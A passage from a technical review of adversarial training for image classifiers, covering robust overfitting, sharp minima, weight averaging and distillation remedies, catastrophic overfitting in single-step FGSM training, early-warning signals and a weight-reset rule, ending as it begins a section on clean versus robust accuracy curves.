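*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* emphasizes the features that the network stops using. Wheels, for example, help to distinguish both cars and trucks from frogs, but they also raise the score for "truck" on a picture of a car, which increases the loss under a one-hot label. Early in training, the network reduces its loss by learning every useful feature. Once the loss is low, the paper argues, the network can reduce it further only by relying less on features that classes share.

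To measure this, the paper works with the last layer of the network, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to score a class. Let $A_i$ be the list of these contributions to the score for class $i$, averaged over attacked test images of that class. The similarity between two classes is the cosine of the angle between their lists, and the class attribution similarity (CAS) adds up the positive similarities:

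$$C_{ij} = \frac{A_i \cdot A_j}{\|A_i\|_2\,\|A_j\|_2}, \qquad \mathrm{CAS} = \sum_{i \ne j} \max(C_{ij}, 0).$$

With ten classes there are 90 ordered pairs, so the maximum is 90.

| Training limit | CAS at epoch 10 | CAS at best checkpoint | CAS at last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 16.7 | 25.6 | 9.0 |
| 12/255 | 15.6 | 18.9 | 8.7 |
| 16/255 | 14.4 | 17.5 | 8.4 |

CAS rises and then falls along with robust accuracy. The paper finds the same late loss of similarity on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet and under an $\ell_2$ limit. With knowledge distillation, where the training labels come partly from a teacher network, CAS differs little between the best and last checkpoints.

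However, CAS alone does not determine robust accuracy. At 8/255, the last checkpoint has a much lower CAS than the network at epoch 10 but is more robust. What else the network learns between the two must more than make up for the lost features.

The paper also proves its claim in a simplified setting, with three classes and a linear model that has one weight for class-specific features and another for shared ones. When the perturbation limit is above some threshold, minimising the robust loss sets the shared weight to zero, although a positive weight would give higher robust accuracy. Label smoothing raises this threshold.

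But the theorem is about minimising the loss over the whole data distribution, with no separate training sample, so its setting lacks the gap between training and test accuracy that is the central feature of robust overfitting. It does show that a lower loss can come with lower accuracy.

### Sharp minima

Stutz and colleagues studied how the robust loss changes with the weights. A minimum is sharp if a small change to the weights raises this loss a lot, and flat if the loss barely changes. The loss on new images has a slightly different shape from the loss on training images, so it can be much higher than the training loss at a sharp minimum, but only a little higher at a flat one.

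Their main measure adds random changes $\nu$ to the weights $w$, with a fresh attack each time:

$$\mathbb{E}_\nu\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_{w+\nu}(x+\delta), y\big)\Big] - \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_w(x+\delta), y\big).$$

They average this over test images and ten random changes to the weights, each up to half the size of the weights in its layer. Making the changes relative to the weights matters because rescaling a network can alter its apparent sharpness without altering any prediction. For their baseline network, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, a common measure of curvature, went from 1,990 to 505 under one rescaling and to 7,936 under another.

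Sharpness rose with robust test loss as soon as overfitting began. Across all the models, the correlation between the two was 0.85 when sharpness was measured with random changes to the weights, but only 0.54 when it was measured with the worst change. The table lists some of the models, with their error rates under AutoAttack converted to accuracies.

| Training method | Sharpness | Final robust training accuracy (%) | Robust test accuracy, best → last (%) | Fall (points) |
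|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD baseline | 1.21 | 89.3 | 45.4 → 37.2 | 8.2 |
| Label smoothing | 0.65 | 92.0 | 46.0 → 38.8 | 7.2 |
| Weight averaging | 1.28 | 90.0 | 47.0 → 40.0 | 7.0 |
| TRADES | 0.57 | 84.2 | 46.6 → 43.3 | 3.3 |
| Label noise | 0.33 | 70.0 | 44.5 → 43.8 | 0.7 |
| Weight perturbation | 0.35 | 56.9 | 46.4 → 45.7 | 0.7 |
| AutoAugment | 0.49 | 52.1 | 46.5 → 46.0 | 0.5 |
| Entropy-SGD | 0.28 | 53.9 | 43.1 → 41.4 | 1.7 |
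| Extra unlabelled images | 0.32 | 56.8 | 51.1 → 51.1 | 0.0 |

(AutoAugment applies stronger random alterations to the training images, and Entropy-SGD is an optimiser that favours flat minima.)

Label smoothing fits this explanation poorly, because it nearly halved the sharpness but removed only one point of the decline in robust accuracy. Entropy-SGD found the flattest minimum in the table but still ended less robust than several other methods. Sharpness tracks the robust loss well, but the robust loss is only loosely related to robust accuracy once the network makes many confident errors.

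Final robust training accuracy separates the methods at least as well as sharpness does. Across the 19 models in the full comparison, test accuracy fell by an average of 0.8 points in the nine that ended with robust training accuracy of 70% or less, and by 5.8 points in the ten that ended above 79%. It is therefore hard to tell whether sharpness causes the decline or just appears when a network fits its training images too closely.

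Dong and colleagues found some independent support for flatness. They compared four measures of complexity across networks, including some trained on random labels, to see whether lower complexity went with a smaller gap between robust accuracy on the training set and on the test set. The flatness of the loss in weight space was the most reliable of the four. Two measures based on the size of the weights and one based on the curvature of the loss around the images failed this test.

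### Optimising the loss instead of the accuracy

Adversarial training is meant to reduce errors under attack, but the attack maximises cross-entropy loss and training minimises it, and a higher loss does not always mean an error. Suppose one permitted version of a dog picture gets a probability of 20% for "dog" and about 9% for each of the other nine classes. The network classifies it correctly, with a loss of 1.61. Another permitted version gets 45% for "dog" and 55% for "cat", so the network misclassifies it, but the loss is only 0.80. An attack that maximises the loss selects the first version and misses the error. Maximising the margin of each wrong class over the right one would find it.

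If this were the main cause of robust overfitting, the network should have many undiscovered errors on its own training images. But AutoAttack, which includes attacks that do not rely on cross-entropy, mostly failed on the training images of Stutz and colleagues' baseline.

The mismatch between loss and accuracy also affects the weight updates, where it is a more plausible cause of the decline. Once the network gives the correct class of an attacked picture a probability of 60%, its accuracy on that picture cannot improve. The loss is still 0.51, so the updates keep pushing the probability towards 1. Most of the late training consists of such updates, and they drive out shared features in the linear model above.

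Stutz and colleagues tested both label smoothing and label noise, which replaces some labels at random. The two methods give the network the same target on average. Robust test accuracy fell by 7.2 points with label smoothing, which ended at 92.0% training accuracy, but by only 0.7 points with label noise, which ended at 70.0%. So softer targets do not prevent the decline if the network can still fit its training set.

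### Where the explanations disagree

The explanations lead to different predictions about stronger attacks. If unsuitable labels cause the decline, a larger perturbation limit should make it worse, because an uncertain answer will be appropriate for more of the attacked images. If Wang and colleagues are right, a strong enough attack should restore the balance.

In experiments that varied the perturbation limit from 0 to 20/255, the decline grew up to about 10/255 and then shrank. Some of the shrinkage may reflect lower accuracy before the decline, since the relative fall in the cross-class paper is about the same at 8, 12 and 16/255. The label explanation can also account for the result, but only with the extra assumption that the network becomes unable to memorise the hardest images.

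A more direct test is to strengthen the attack only after the learning rate drops. Wang and colleagues did this by raising the training limit from 8/255 to 10, 12 or 16/255 while still testing at 8/255, and the decline shrank. With a limit of 12/255, the averaged weights reached more than 57% robust accuracy under PGD-20, but a limit of 16/255 reduced robustness. The smaller decline favours the game explanation over the simplest version of the label explanation. It would also be expected if the decline depends on how closely the network fits its training images, because stronger attacks are harder to fit.

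The network picks up harmful patterns in the game explanation and drops useful ones in the shared-feature explanation, but both can happen in the same run. A low learning rate lets the network fit hard images, and training on one-hot labels pushes it towards certainty about them. To become certain, it could stop using features that also count towards other classes and memorise fragile details instead. This close fit would probably be a sharp minimum.

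This combined account is plausible and fits most of the results, but the evidence for its parts comes from separate experiments. The best-supported part is that robust accuracy declines when the model fits the attacked training images very closely. There is weaker evidence for why this reduces robustness on new images, when a close fit does little harm in ordinary training.

### What the remedies add

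A remedy can remove the decline by making the network worse throughout training, so it should be compared with the baseline's best checkpoint. Rice and colleagues made this comparison in 2020 for weight penalties and data augmentation, and none of them improved on early stopping. Entropy-SGD also falls short in Stutz and colleagues' table. It loses only 1.7 points from its best score, but that score is below the baseline's best.

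Later methods do better. The next table gives Wang and colleagues' results for a ResNet-18 trained for 200 epochs. They chose the best checkpoint on a validation set, and all scores are accuracies under AutoAttack.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, best → last (%) | CIFAR-100, best → last (%) | Tiny-ImageNet, best → last (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 47.51 → 42.31 | 24.84 → 19.80 | 17.29 → 14.19 |
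| Weight averaging | 49.89 → 43.83 | 25.83 → 20.51 | 19.47 → 15.56 |
| Temporal ensembling | 50.12 → 49.09 | 25.84 → 24.99 | 18.02 → 16.13 |
| Distillation with weight averaging | 49.82 → 49.37 | 25.66 → 25.65 | 19.46 → 19.51 |
| Weight perturbation | 50.09 → 49.85 | 25.16 → 25.01 | 18.12 → 18.07 |
| ReBAT | 51.13 → 51.22 | 27.60 → 27.29 | 20.54 → 19.79 |

Weight averaging alone raises the best robust accuracy but does not stop the decline that follows. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy falls 6.1 points with averaging and 5.2 without it. The average typically reaches back only a few epochs, while the decline lasts for a hundred, so the average eventually deteriorates along with the underlying weights. Stutz and colleagues' averaged network was also about as sharp as their baseline.

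Combining averaging with distillation nearly removes the decline. The teacher's probabilities replace part of each one-hot label, so training pushes the student less toward certainty on hard images. The two methods in the table may average the weights differently, but the contrast suggests that most of the benefit comes from the softer, image-specific labels. Temporal ensembling also supplies such labels, but on Tiny-ImageNet its robust accuracy still fell by 1.9 points and ended below that of the best checkpoint from plain PGD training.

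Weight perturbation attacks the weights as well as the images. Before each update, it shifts the weights in a direction that raises the robust loss and computes the gradient there, which discourages sharp minima. It cut the decline in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0.2 points, and the last checkpoint beat the best one from plain PGD training by 2.3 points. This is good evidence that flatter minima reduce the decline, but it is not conclusive, because weight perturbation also limited final training accuracy to 56.9% in Stutz and colleagues' experiment. They found that the decline returns if the perturbation is too weak.

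ReBAT is Wang and colleagues' own method. It uses a smaller cut in the learning rate and adds a penalty when the network's predictions differ from those of its averaged weights:

$$L\big(f_\theta(x'), y\big) + \lambda\, D\big(f_\theta(x'),\, f_{\bar\theta}(x')\big),$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $\bar\theta$ the average. They present the penalty as a way to flatten the loss and rebalance the game. But the averaged network also acts as a teacher that supplies soft labels, so the result supports the label explanation about equally well.

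ReBAT also shows that longer training need not reduce robustness. Wang and colleagues combined it with CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another and mixes their labels. Training this combination for 500 epochs instead of 200 raised final AutoAttack accuracy from 50.22% to 51.32%. With CutMix and ordinary weight averaging, the extra 300 epochs raised it by only 0.1 points.

### Weight averaging in the FastAT benchmark

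The FastAT benchmark appears to show a much larger benefit from weight averaging. Pan and Yao list PGD training with and without it on three datasets.

| Dataset | Clean, without → with averaging (%) | AutoAttack, without → with averaging (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.35 → 82.36 | 44.33 → 50.49 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.11 → 57.62 | 21.44 → 26.90 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 51.37 → 48.07 | 17.04 → 19.77 |

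The benchmark keeps the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on validation images, so these differences are between best checkpoints, not between the best and the last. The fair comparison is with the best checkpoints of Wang and colleagues, where averaging raised AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.4 points, compared with 6.2 in the benchmark.

The clean accuracies differ even more clearly. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, averaging raised clean accuracy at the best checkpoint by 1.3 to 4.3 points across the three datasets. In the benchmark, the averaged version has lower clean accuracy on all three.

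Label smoothing could explain part of this. In Dong and colleagues' results, it lowered clean accuracy at the best checkpoint by 1.1 points and raised AutoAttack accuracy by 1.3. Pan and Yao use strong smoothing, with a factor of 0.4, but may not have applied it to plain PGD training. If they did not, the 6.2-point difference combines the effects of smoothing and averaging.

The plain version may also have begun to overfit by the time it reached its best validation score. Its high clean accuracy and low robust accuracy are closer to those of Wang and colleagues' final PGD checkpoint (84.67% clean, 42.31% robust) than to those of their best one (81.61% clean, 47.51% robust). The benchmark's description of its settings is not enough to distinguish between these possibilities, so the whole difference should not be attributed to averaging.

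### More training data

If close fitting causes the decline, more training images should reduce it, because they are harder for a network of a given size to memorise. Stutz and colleagues' run with extra unlabelled images is the clearest case. Robust test accuracy was at its highest, 51.1%, at the end of training, and was only 5.7 points below robust training accuracy, compared with 52.1 points for the baseline. Unlike most remedies, the extra images also raised the best robust test accuracy substantially, by 5.7 points.

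Rice and colleagues' run with 500,000 extra images also suggests this, since robust accuracy fluctuated but did not steadily decline. The choice of checkpoint still mattered a great deal.

These runs do not show how many images are enough, because the number of repetitions also matters. A 150-epoch run on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 uses each of the 50,000 training images 150 times. With 550,000 images and the same batch size and number of updates, it would use each one only about 14 times. If robust accuracy then did not decline, the reason might be that the network had not yet had time to memorise the training images. To separate the two effects, a researcher would need to extend the run with more images until its robust training accuracy matched that of the smaller run.

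Generated images can enlarge the training set much further. Pan and Yao note that leading RobustBench models increasingly use hundreds of millions of them. They ban such data from their own benchmark, partly to keep the comparison between training methods fair. Their more serious concern is that, with enough generated images, some may closely resemble test images, which would inflate the robustness scores. They cite *Rethinking RobustBench*, a 2025 paper they wrote with two colleagues, on this point.

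Near-copies of test images in the training set could change the shape of the robust test accuracy curve as well as its height. Memorising them improves the test score, so robust test accuracy could stay level or rise while robustness on unrelated images declines. One check is to remove the generated images closest to the test set, retrain, and compare the best and last checkpoints again. Another is to score both checkpoints on newly collected photographs of the same classes.

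## The sudden collapse of robustness in single-step training

A model trained with FGSM can do well for twenty epochs and then lose all its robustness within one, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM perturbations limited to 8/255. Around epoch 23, test accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

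When robustness collapses, test accuracy under PGD falls to near zero, while FGSM accuracy holds steady or rises and clean accuracy rises. Recognising the collapse requires all three curves. If they all fell together, the run would more likely have diverged, and without the PGD curve, the other two would look like progress. Pan's definition can be applied to a training log. It requires validation accuracy under PGD-10 to drop by more than 30 points in one epoch and stay below 10% for the next three, while FGSM accuracy stays above 30%.

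The timing of the collapse varies a lot. For plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it came around epoch 13 in Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, and around epoch 30 in Xie, Wang and colleagues (2021), *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer*. When Xie and colleagues started FGSM from a random point, the collapse came around epoch 180 of 200. A 30-epoch run of the same method could therefore have ended before the collapse.

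Training with other weak attacks can also collapse. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli saw this with a one-step version of DeepFool, which aims for the nearest decision boundary, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw it with PGD-2 at large perturbation limits. On ImageNet, however, plain FGSM training did not collapse at perturbation limits of 2/255 or 4/255.

### How it differs from the slow decline

Rice and colleagues separate catastrophic overfitting from robust overfitting by the attack that reveals it and by whether the training images show it.

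| | Catastrophic overfitting | Robust overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Usually within an epoch | Over tens of epochs |
| Attack that reveals it | One stronger than the training attack | The training attack itself |
| Accuracy on training images under a strong attack | Falls to near zero | Keeps rising |
| Clean test accuracy | Rises | Usually steady or slightly higher |

The slow decline in robustness and the sudden collapse can occur independently. In Rice and colleagues' FGSM runs, robust accuracy declined slowly with steps of 7/255 and collapsed only with steps of 10/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's method prevented the collapse for 200 epochs, but training for more than 30 epochs still made the network slightly less robust on test images.

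*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* argues for a common mechanism, the loss of features that several classes share. The paper's similarity score dropped to 2.1 after a collapse, which it interprets as an almost complete loss of these features. This is weak evidence about the cause, because the score is computed from attacked images, and a network that misclassifies nearly all of them would probably score differently whatever caused the collapse.

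### The 2020 discovery and the minibatch check

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) coined the term "catastrophic overfitting" in *Fast is better than free*. Most researchers had dismissed FGSM training as ineffective, but they found that it worked if the attack began at a random point inside the perturbation limit. Their fastest CIFAR-10 run reached 45% robust accuracy in about 6 minutes, compared with 17 minutes for PGD-7 training with the same speed-ups. The table shows how easily the method failed, with robust accuracy measured under PGD-50 with ten random starts.

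| FGSM training | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No random start, step 8/255 | 85.18 | 0.00 |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14 | 38.86 |
| Random start, step 8/255 | 85.32 | 44.01 |
| Random start, step 10/255 | 83.81 | 46.06 |
| Random start, step 16/255 | 86.05 | 0.00 |
| The same, stopped early | 70.93 | 40.38 |

To stop a run when robustness collapses, "Fast is better than free" attacks a single minibatch of training images with PGD-5 at the end of each epoch and ends training if accuracy on it suddenly drops. Training images are enough for this check because the collapse affects them too.

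Running the check on a batch of 128 images takes 640 passes, well under 1% of the compute for an epoch of FGSM training. At 40% accuracy, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a fall to zero but too large to detect a slow decline.

Stopping early preserves robustness but leaves the network undertrained. Clean accuracy in the stopped runs was about 71%, some 14 points lower than in the runs that finished, probably because training ended while the learning rate was still high. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also found that stopping early often greatly reduced clean accuracy.

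### Why a single step stops working

FGSM treats the loss as linear across the permitted region. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure how nearly this is true with gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at a picture and the gradient at a random point nearby:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x),y),\; \nabla_x L(f_\theta(x+\eta),y)\big)\Big], \qquad \eta \text{ uniform in } [-\epsilon,\epsilon]^d .$$

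Gradient alignment equals 1 when the loss is linear in the region and is near 0 when the gradients at the two points are unrelated. During the collapse at epoch 23, it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch.

FGSM can fail even on an image with a single pixel. Suppose the pixel's intensity is 120 and raising it by $u$ levels gives a loss of $1 + 0.3u - 0.05u^2$. The slope at the original image is positive, so FGSM raises the intensity by the full 8 levels. This lowers the loss from 1 to 0.2, making the image easier to classify. PGD with steps of 2 levels moves to 122 and then to 124, where the loss is 1.4. The slope there is negative, so PGD reverses direction and stays near the peak at 123.

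Collapsed networks do have losses of this shape. After FGSM training had collapsed, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found a new decision boundary along the FGSM direction, and small FGSM perturbations caused more errors than full-sized ones. (When DeepFool training collapsed, the attack's perturbations had instead become too small to cause errors.) *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* calls training images whose loss falls under attack "abnormal adversarial examples" and reports that a few of them appear before the collapse.

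This also explains why the network rarely recovers by itself. Once FGSM produces images that the network classifies easily, training no longer includes the images that PGD would find, so the updates do little to correct the network's errors on them.

This can happen when very little of a network changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a network with a single layer of four filters, and its robustness also collapsed. One filter had turned into an edge detector that strongly amplifies fine noise. When they set it to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71, about its level before the collapse. They found no such filter in deep networks. Pan restored the layers of a ResNet-18 that had changed most to their earlier values, but robust accuracy rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse.

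The best evidence that lost linearity causes the collapse is an experiment by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, who added a penalty on low gradient alignment, called GradAlign, to FGSM training. The penalty prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 at every perturbation limit they tried, up to 32/255, but made training about three times slower.

It is less clear why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues thought it made the attacks more varied, since plain FGSM changes every intensity by the full amount. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing every change in PGD-10 training to the full amount as well. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD-10 training, so that kind of variety isn't necessary.

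They proposed instead that a random start works by shortening the attack. With step size $\alpha$ and $d$ intensities, the mean squared length of the change is

$$d\left(-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} + \frac{\epsilon^2}{3}\right).$$

With a limit of 8/255 and steps of 10/255, FGSM with a random start produces changes about as long, on average, as those of plain FGSM with steps of 7/255. The linear approximation of the loss is more accurate over a shorter distance. Plain FGSM training with steps of 7/255 did almost as well as the version with a random start (45.35% against 45.60%, both with early stopping).

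A later result does not fit this explanation. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli kept the random start but stopped clipping the result to the perturbation limit. With a step of $\epsilon$, the resulting perturbation is typically 1.15 times as long as that of plain FGSM. Yet robust accuracy rose from 43.57% to 47.56%, and training worked at limits up to 11/255 instead of 8/255. Length evidently matters when the attack has no random start, but it cannot be the full explanation.

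*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) explains the collapse by comparing it to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to respond to a planted trigger. In this account, the FGSM pattern is the trigger.

### The collapse batch by batch

Pan provides the most detailed record of a collapse, having retrained a ResNet-18 with plain FGSM under the FastAT protocol. All three seeds collapsed between epochs 19 and 21. An epoch-by-epoch log shows the collapse only as the single drop from 45% to 0.5% mentioned earlier, with no consistent warning.

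Pan therefore saved the raw weights and their running average every 100 batches, about a quarter of an epoch. These checkpoints gave the figures quoted earlier. Within 100 batches, the raw weights' PGD-10 accuracy fell from 44% to 11% and their clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%, while the averaged weights kept 44 to 46% robust accuracy. The cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD perturbations fell from 0.82 to 0.00. With checkpoints every 25 batches, the steep part of the collapse lasted 75 batches.

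The averaged model is stable largely because it changes slowly. With a decay rate of 0.9995, the latest 100 updates contribute only about 5% of the average, so it could hardly have collapsed at the same moment as the current model. The later epochs are more informative. In the FastAT logs, the current model collapsed 11 times on CIFAR-10. The averaged model followed 6 to 24 epochs later in four of those cases and never collapsed in the other seven. On CIFAR-100, it followed in all nine collapses that Pan could trace, after 1 to 29 epochs. Averaging therefore delays collapse, sometimes long enough for the run to finish.

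The network loses robustness on different images at different times. Pan tracked 1,000 validation images with the attack's random start fixed. Of those that the network initially classified correctly under attack, 16% failed at least 100 batches before the median image. The healthy network tended to have a small margin between the right class and the next best on these images. Images failed in a similar order when training used a second seed (rank correlation 0.48).

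A short attack can miss the collapse entirely, as PGD-3 did here with its reading of 86%. Pan attributes this to gradient masking, in which the loss becomes so flat around the images that a short attack stalls, while a longer one still finds the errors. This explanation is hard to reconcile with Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's finding that small FGSM perturbations work better than large ones after a collapse, though collapsed networks may differ from one another in this respect. Wong and colleagues' minibatch check used five steps and worked in their runs, but ten steps would be safer and would still add only about 1% to the compute for FGSM training.

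### What the training loss shows

Pan also tested whether the training loss changes between robust and collapsed weights. Let $w$ be the raw weights and $\bar w$ their average at the same moment. The experiment evaluates the networks on the straight line between them,

$$w(\alpha) = \bar w + \alpha(w - \bar w), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1,$$

and recomputes the FGSM attack for each one. Pan did this for twelve pairs of checkpoints, six from before the collapse and six from after it.

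The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level along every path and was no lower at the collapsed end. On the paths from after the collapse, PGD-10 accuracy fell by 69 to 77% of its starting value, mostly beyond $\alpha = 0.6$. A network can therefore move from robust to non-robust weights without passing through a region of high training loss.

The percentages make the loss look flatter than it is. The FastAT protocol uses strong label smoothing, which gives the right class a target of 64% and each of the other nine 4%. If Pan's loss includes this smoothing, the lowest possible loss is 1.44, and uniform guessing gives 2.30. A variation of 7.5% around a loss of 2 is 0.15, or about a sixth of the range between those two values. This is still small compared with losing most of the robustness.

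In the runs of Xie and colleagues, the FGSM loss dropped suddenly at the collapse, which looks even more like success than a flat loss does. A flat or falling training loss in single-step training is therefore not evidence that the network has converged to a robust solution. That evidence has to come from the loss under a stronger attack, such as PGD. Before the collapse that Andriushchenko and Flammarion plotted, the average PGD loss was never more than 1.05 times the FGSM loss, and then a wide gap opened. Computing both losses on a fixed sample of training images would show convergence much better than the training loss alone.

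Pan also concludes that random gradient noise carries the weights into the collapsed region because the loss hardly pushes them back. The weak push follows from the measurements, but the random drift is doubtful for plain FGSM training. Runs with three different seeds collapsed within three epochs of one another, which would be surprising if the drift were random. Pan also says elsewhere that the drift in plain FGSM training has a persistent bias.

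### Warning signs before the collapse

The clearest early sign of collapse in Pan's runs is a drop in agreement between the FGSM and PGD directions. Their cosine similarity, measured every 50 batches, fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before PGD-10 accuracy fell. An epoch has 383 batches, so testing only at the end of each epoch can miss this decline entirely.

Fluctuations in this cosine may be an earlier sign of collapse. Over the last 3,000 batches before the collapse, or about eight epochs, its variance rose by a factor of 150 to 280, and successive values became more strongly correlated. Many systems behave like this as they approach an abrupt change. But Pan found the pattern afterwards, in two seeds, and similar statistics computed from epoch-level curves gave a warning in only 3 of 11 collapses. The gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy is no more reliable as a warning, because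 healthy runs sometimes show gaps of 15 points.

One signal of the collapse doesn't require running PGD. *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling* (Vivek and Babu, 2020) divides the loss on attacked images by the loss on the same images before the attack. A ratio below 1 means that the attack is lowering the loss instead of raising it. In FGSM training on MNIST, the ratio rose at first, then decayed quickly and fell below 1 after about 2,000 batches. In PGD training, it rose and levelled off. Plain FGSM training already computes both losses, so logging the ratio requires no extra forward or backward passes. Logging the share of images whose loss falls would be more sensitive, since a few abnormal examples can appear while the average ratio still looks normal.

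Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020), in *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*, measure changes in the gradient through the length of an attack. In a Frank-Wolfe attack, each step moves part of the way towards the corner of the permitted region that the gradient signs point to. The final change is a weighted average of those corners. For two steps with weights $a_0$ and $a_1$, its length as a share of the maximum is

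$$\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\epsilon\sqrt d} = \sqrt{1 - 2a_0a_1(1-\cos\beta)},$$

where $\beta$ is the angle between the two sets of signs. If no sign changes, the ratio is 1. If half of them flip and the weights are one third and two thirds, it is 0.75.

In an FGSM run that collapsed around epoch 23, the ratio was high at epoch 15 and fell as the collapse set in. The two-step attack fooled the network only 16% of the time, so the problem was visible in the length of its perturbations but would have been missed by looking at its success rate. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts show that the ratio falls together with robust accuracy, but they don't show that it falls early enough to be a useful warning.

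### Resetting to the averaged weights

Most remedies for the collapse change the attack or the loss. *SORA* (2026) lists methods that add noise to the attack and methods that adapt its step size, among others. Pan instead changes the weights, using the running average as a backup. After each epoch $t$, Pan applies the following rule.

1. Measure the raw weights' validation accuracy under PGD-10, $p_t$.
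2. Subtract it from the best value so far: $g_t = \max_{s\le t} p_s - p_t$.
3. If $g_t$ is more than 8 points, replace the raw weights with their average and carry on training.

The rule also requires at least three epochs between resets and allows no more than five resets per run. If the best accuracy is 55% and the next epoch gives 45%, the 10-point drop triggers a reset. The averaged weights may score only 50% at first, and the waiting period gives them time to recover. The rule needs no extra attacks because the FastAT protocol already measures PGD-10 accuracy after each epoch.

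Pan used earlier runs to choose a threshold of 8 points below the best accuracy. Over 600 epochs of healthy runs, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best. In every collapse, it was at least 9.6 points below at the first abnormal epoch. The threshold is roughly midway between these two figures and well above the sampling noise between epochs, which is about 1 point on 1,000 images.

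The CIFAR-10 tests used a stronger training method than plain FGSM, which added penalties for differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. The next table gives final accuracies under AutoAttack.

| Threshold (points) | AutoAttack accuracy of each run (%) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50.42, 49.90, 50.54 | Unnecessary resets in every run |
| 5 | 50.72, 50.43, 50.57, 50.63 | No harm |
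| 8 | 50.19, 50.40, 50.61, 50.60 | Resets in the third run only |
| 10 | 7.94 | Reset one epoch too late |
| 12 | 50.40, 7.84 | One of two runs collapsed |

The run that failed with a threshold of 10 used the same seed as the third run with a threshold of 8, and the two were identical up to epoch 18. At epoch 19, accuracy was far enough below its best to trigger a reset at 8 but not at 10. By the next epoch, the average included too many bad updates to be a useful backup. Unnecessary resets lowered accuracy by at most about half a point, so for a new dataset or schedule it is better to set the threshold too low than too high.

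The four good results at a threshold of 8 are weaker evidence for the rule than they appear. Without the rule, the second and third seeds collapsed. With it, the second seed finished without any resets, so the rule cannot have rescued it. Its random draws must have been different, which fits Pan's warning that extra tests can change which seeds collapse. The rule therefore saved only the third seed, for which Pan reports three resets in one place and four in another. Resetting that seed once at epoch 18, without any detection, worked almost as well, with 49.99% accuracy under AutoAttack. This supports the idea that the averaged weights make a good backup, but the evidence again comes from the third seed alone.

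The rule never triggered on CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet, so the good scores there aren't evidence that it works. It also fails on plain FGSM training, where it ended at 38.34% under AutoAttack, about the same as the FastAT benchmark's result for averaging alone. In that setting, the average deteriorates along with the raw weights, and without a cap the rule reset the raw weights 68 times in 100 epochs. The study has one author and used three or four seeds per dataset, so an independent replication would be useful.

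The rule would have missed one collapse, in the second seed's run without resets. As mentioned earlier, validation accuracy under PGD-10 stayed at 59.2% in that run. The cosine between the attack directions was also healthy, at 0.854, but accuracy on the test images was only 7.57% under AutoAttack. Pan concludes that no validation measurement could have revealed the collapse, but the clean curve might have. Clean test accuracy reached 92.6% in that run, whereas the healthy runs ended between 79% and 81%. If clean validation accuracy rose as much, the jump would have been a good reason to run AutoAttack on the checkpoint.

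## When the curves cross

In a healthy adversarial training run, the robust curve stays below the clean curve throughout. If it rises above the clean curve on the same images, the attack or the measurement is faulty. A crossing between the robust curves for two attacks can also reveal a failing attack, though some other crossings in the same log are harmless. The ranking of two training methods can also change with the attack, but this section covers only crossings between curves of a single model.

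### Why robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy

For each test image $x_i$, let $c_i = 1$ if the network classifies the unaltered image correctly, and 0 otherwise. As before, let $r_i = 1$ if it correctly classifies every picture that the threat model permits. The unaltered image is one of those pictures, because a change of zero is within any limit. So $r_i = 1$ implies $c_i = 1$, which means that $r_i \le c_i$ for every image. Averaging over the images gives

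$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{true}} \le \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}}.$$

The proof requires that clean and robust accuracy be measured on the same images, with the same network in the same mode, and that the threat model allow the attacker to leave an image unchanged. An attack that must put a sticker on every image doesn't meet the last condition, and the sticker could in principle help the network classify the image correctly.

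Measured robust accuracy can break the inequality, because a real attack returns a single picture and that picture may be easier than the original. Let $b$ be the share of images that the attack breaks, meaning that the network gets them right unaltered and wrong under attack. Let $h$ be the share that the attack helps, turning a wrong answer into a right one. Then

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{rob}}^{A} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}} = h - b .$$

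The curves cross when $h$ exceeds $b$. But any $h$ above zero inflates the measured robust accuracy, because the network misclassifies the images counted in $h$ when there is no attack. Only images that it classifies correctly both with and without the attack can be robust, so $\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{true}} \le \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{rob}}^{A} - h$. This tighter bound is worth computing even when the curves don't cross, and it requires only the per-image results of the two tests, with no extra attacks.

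### An example with five images

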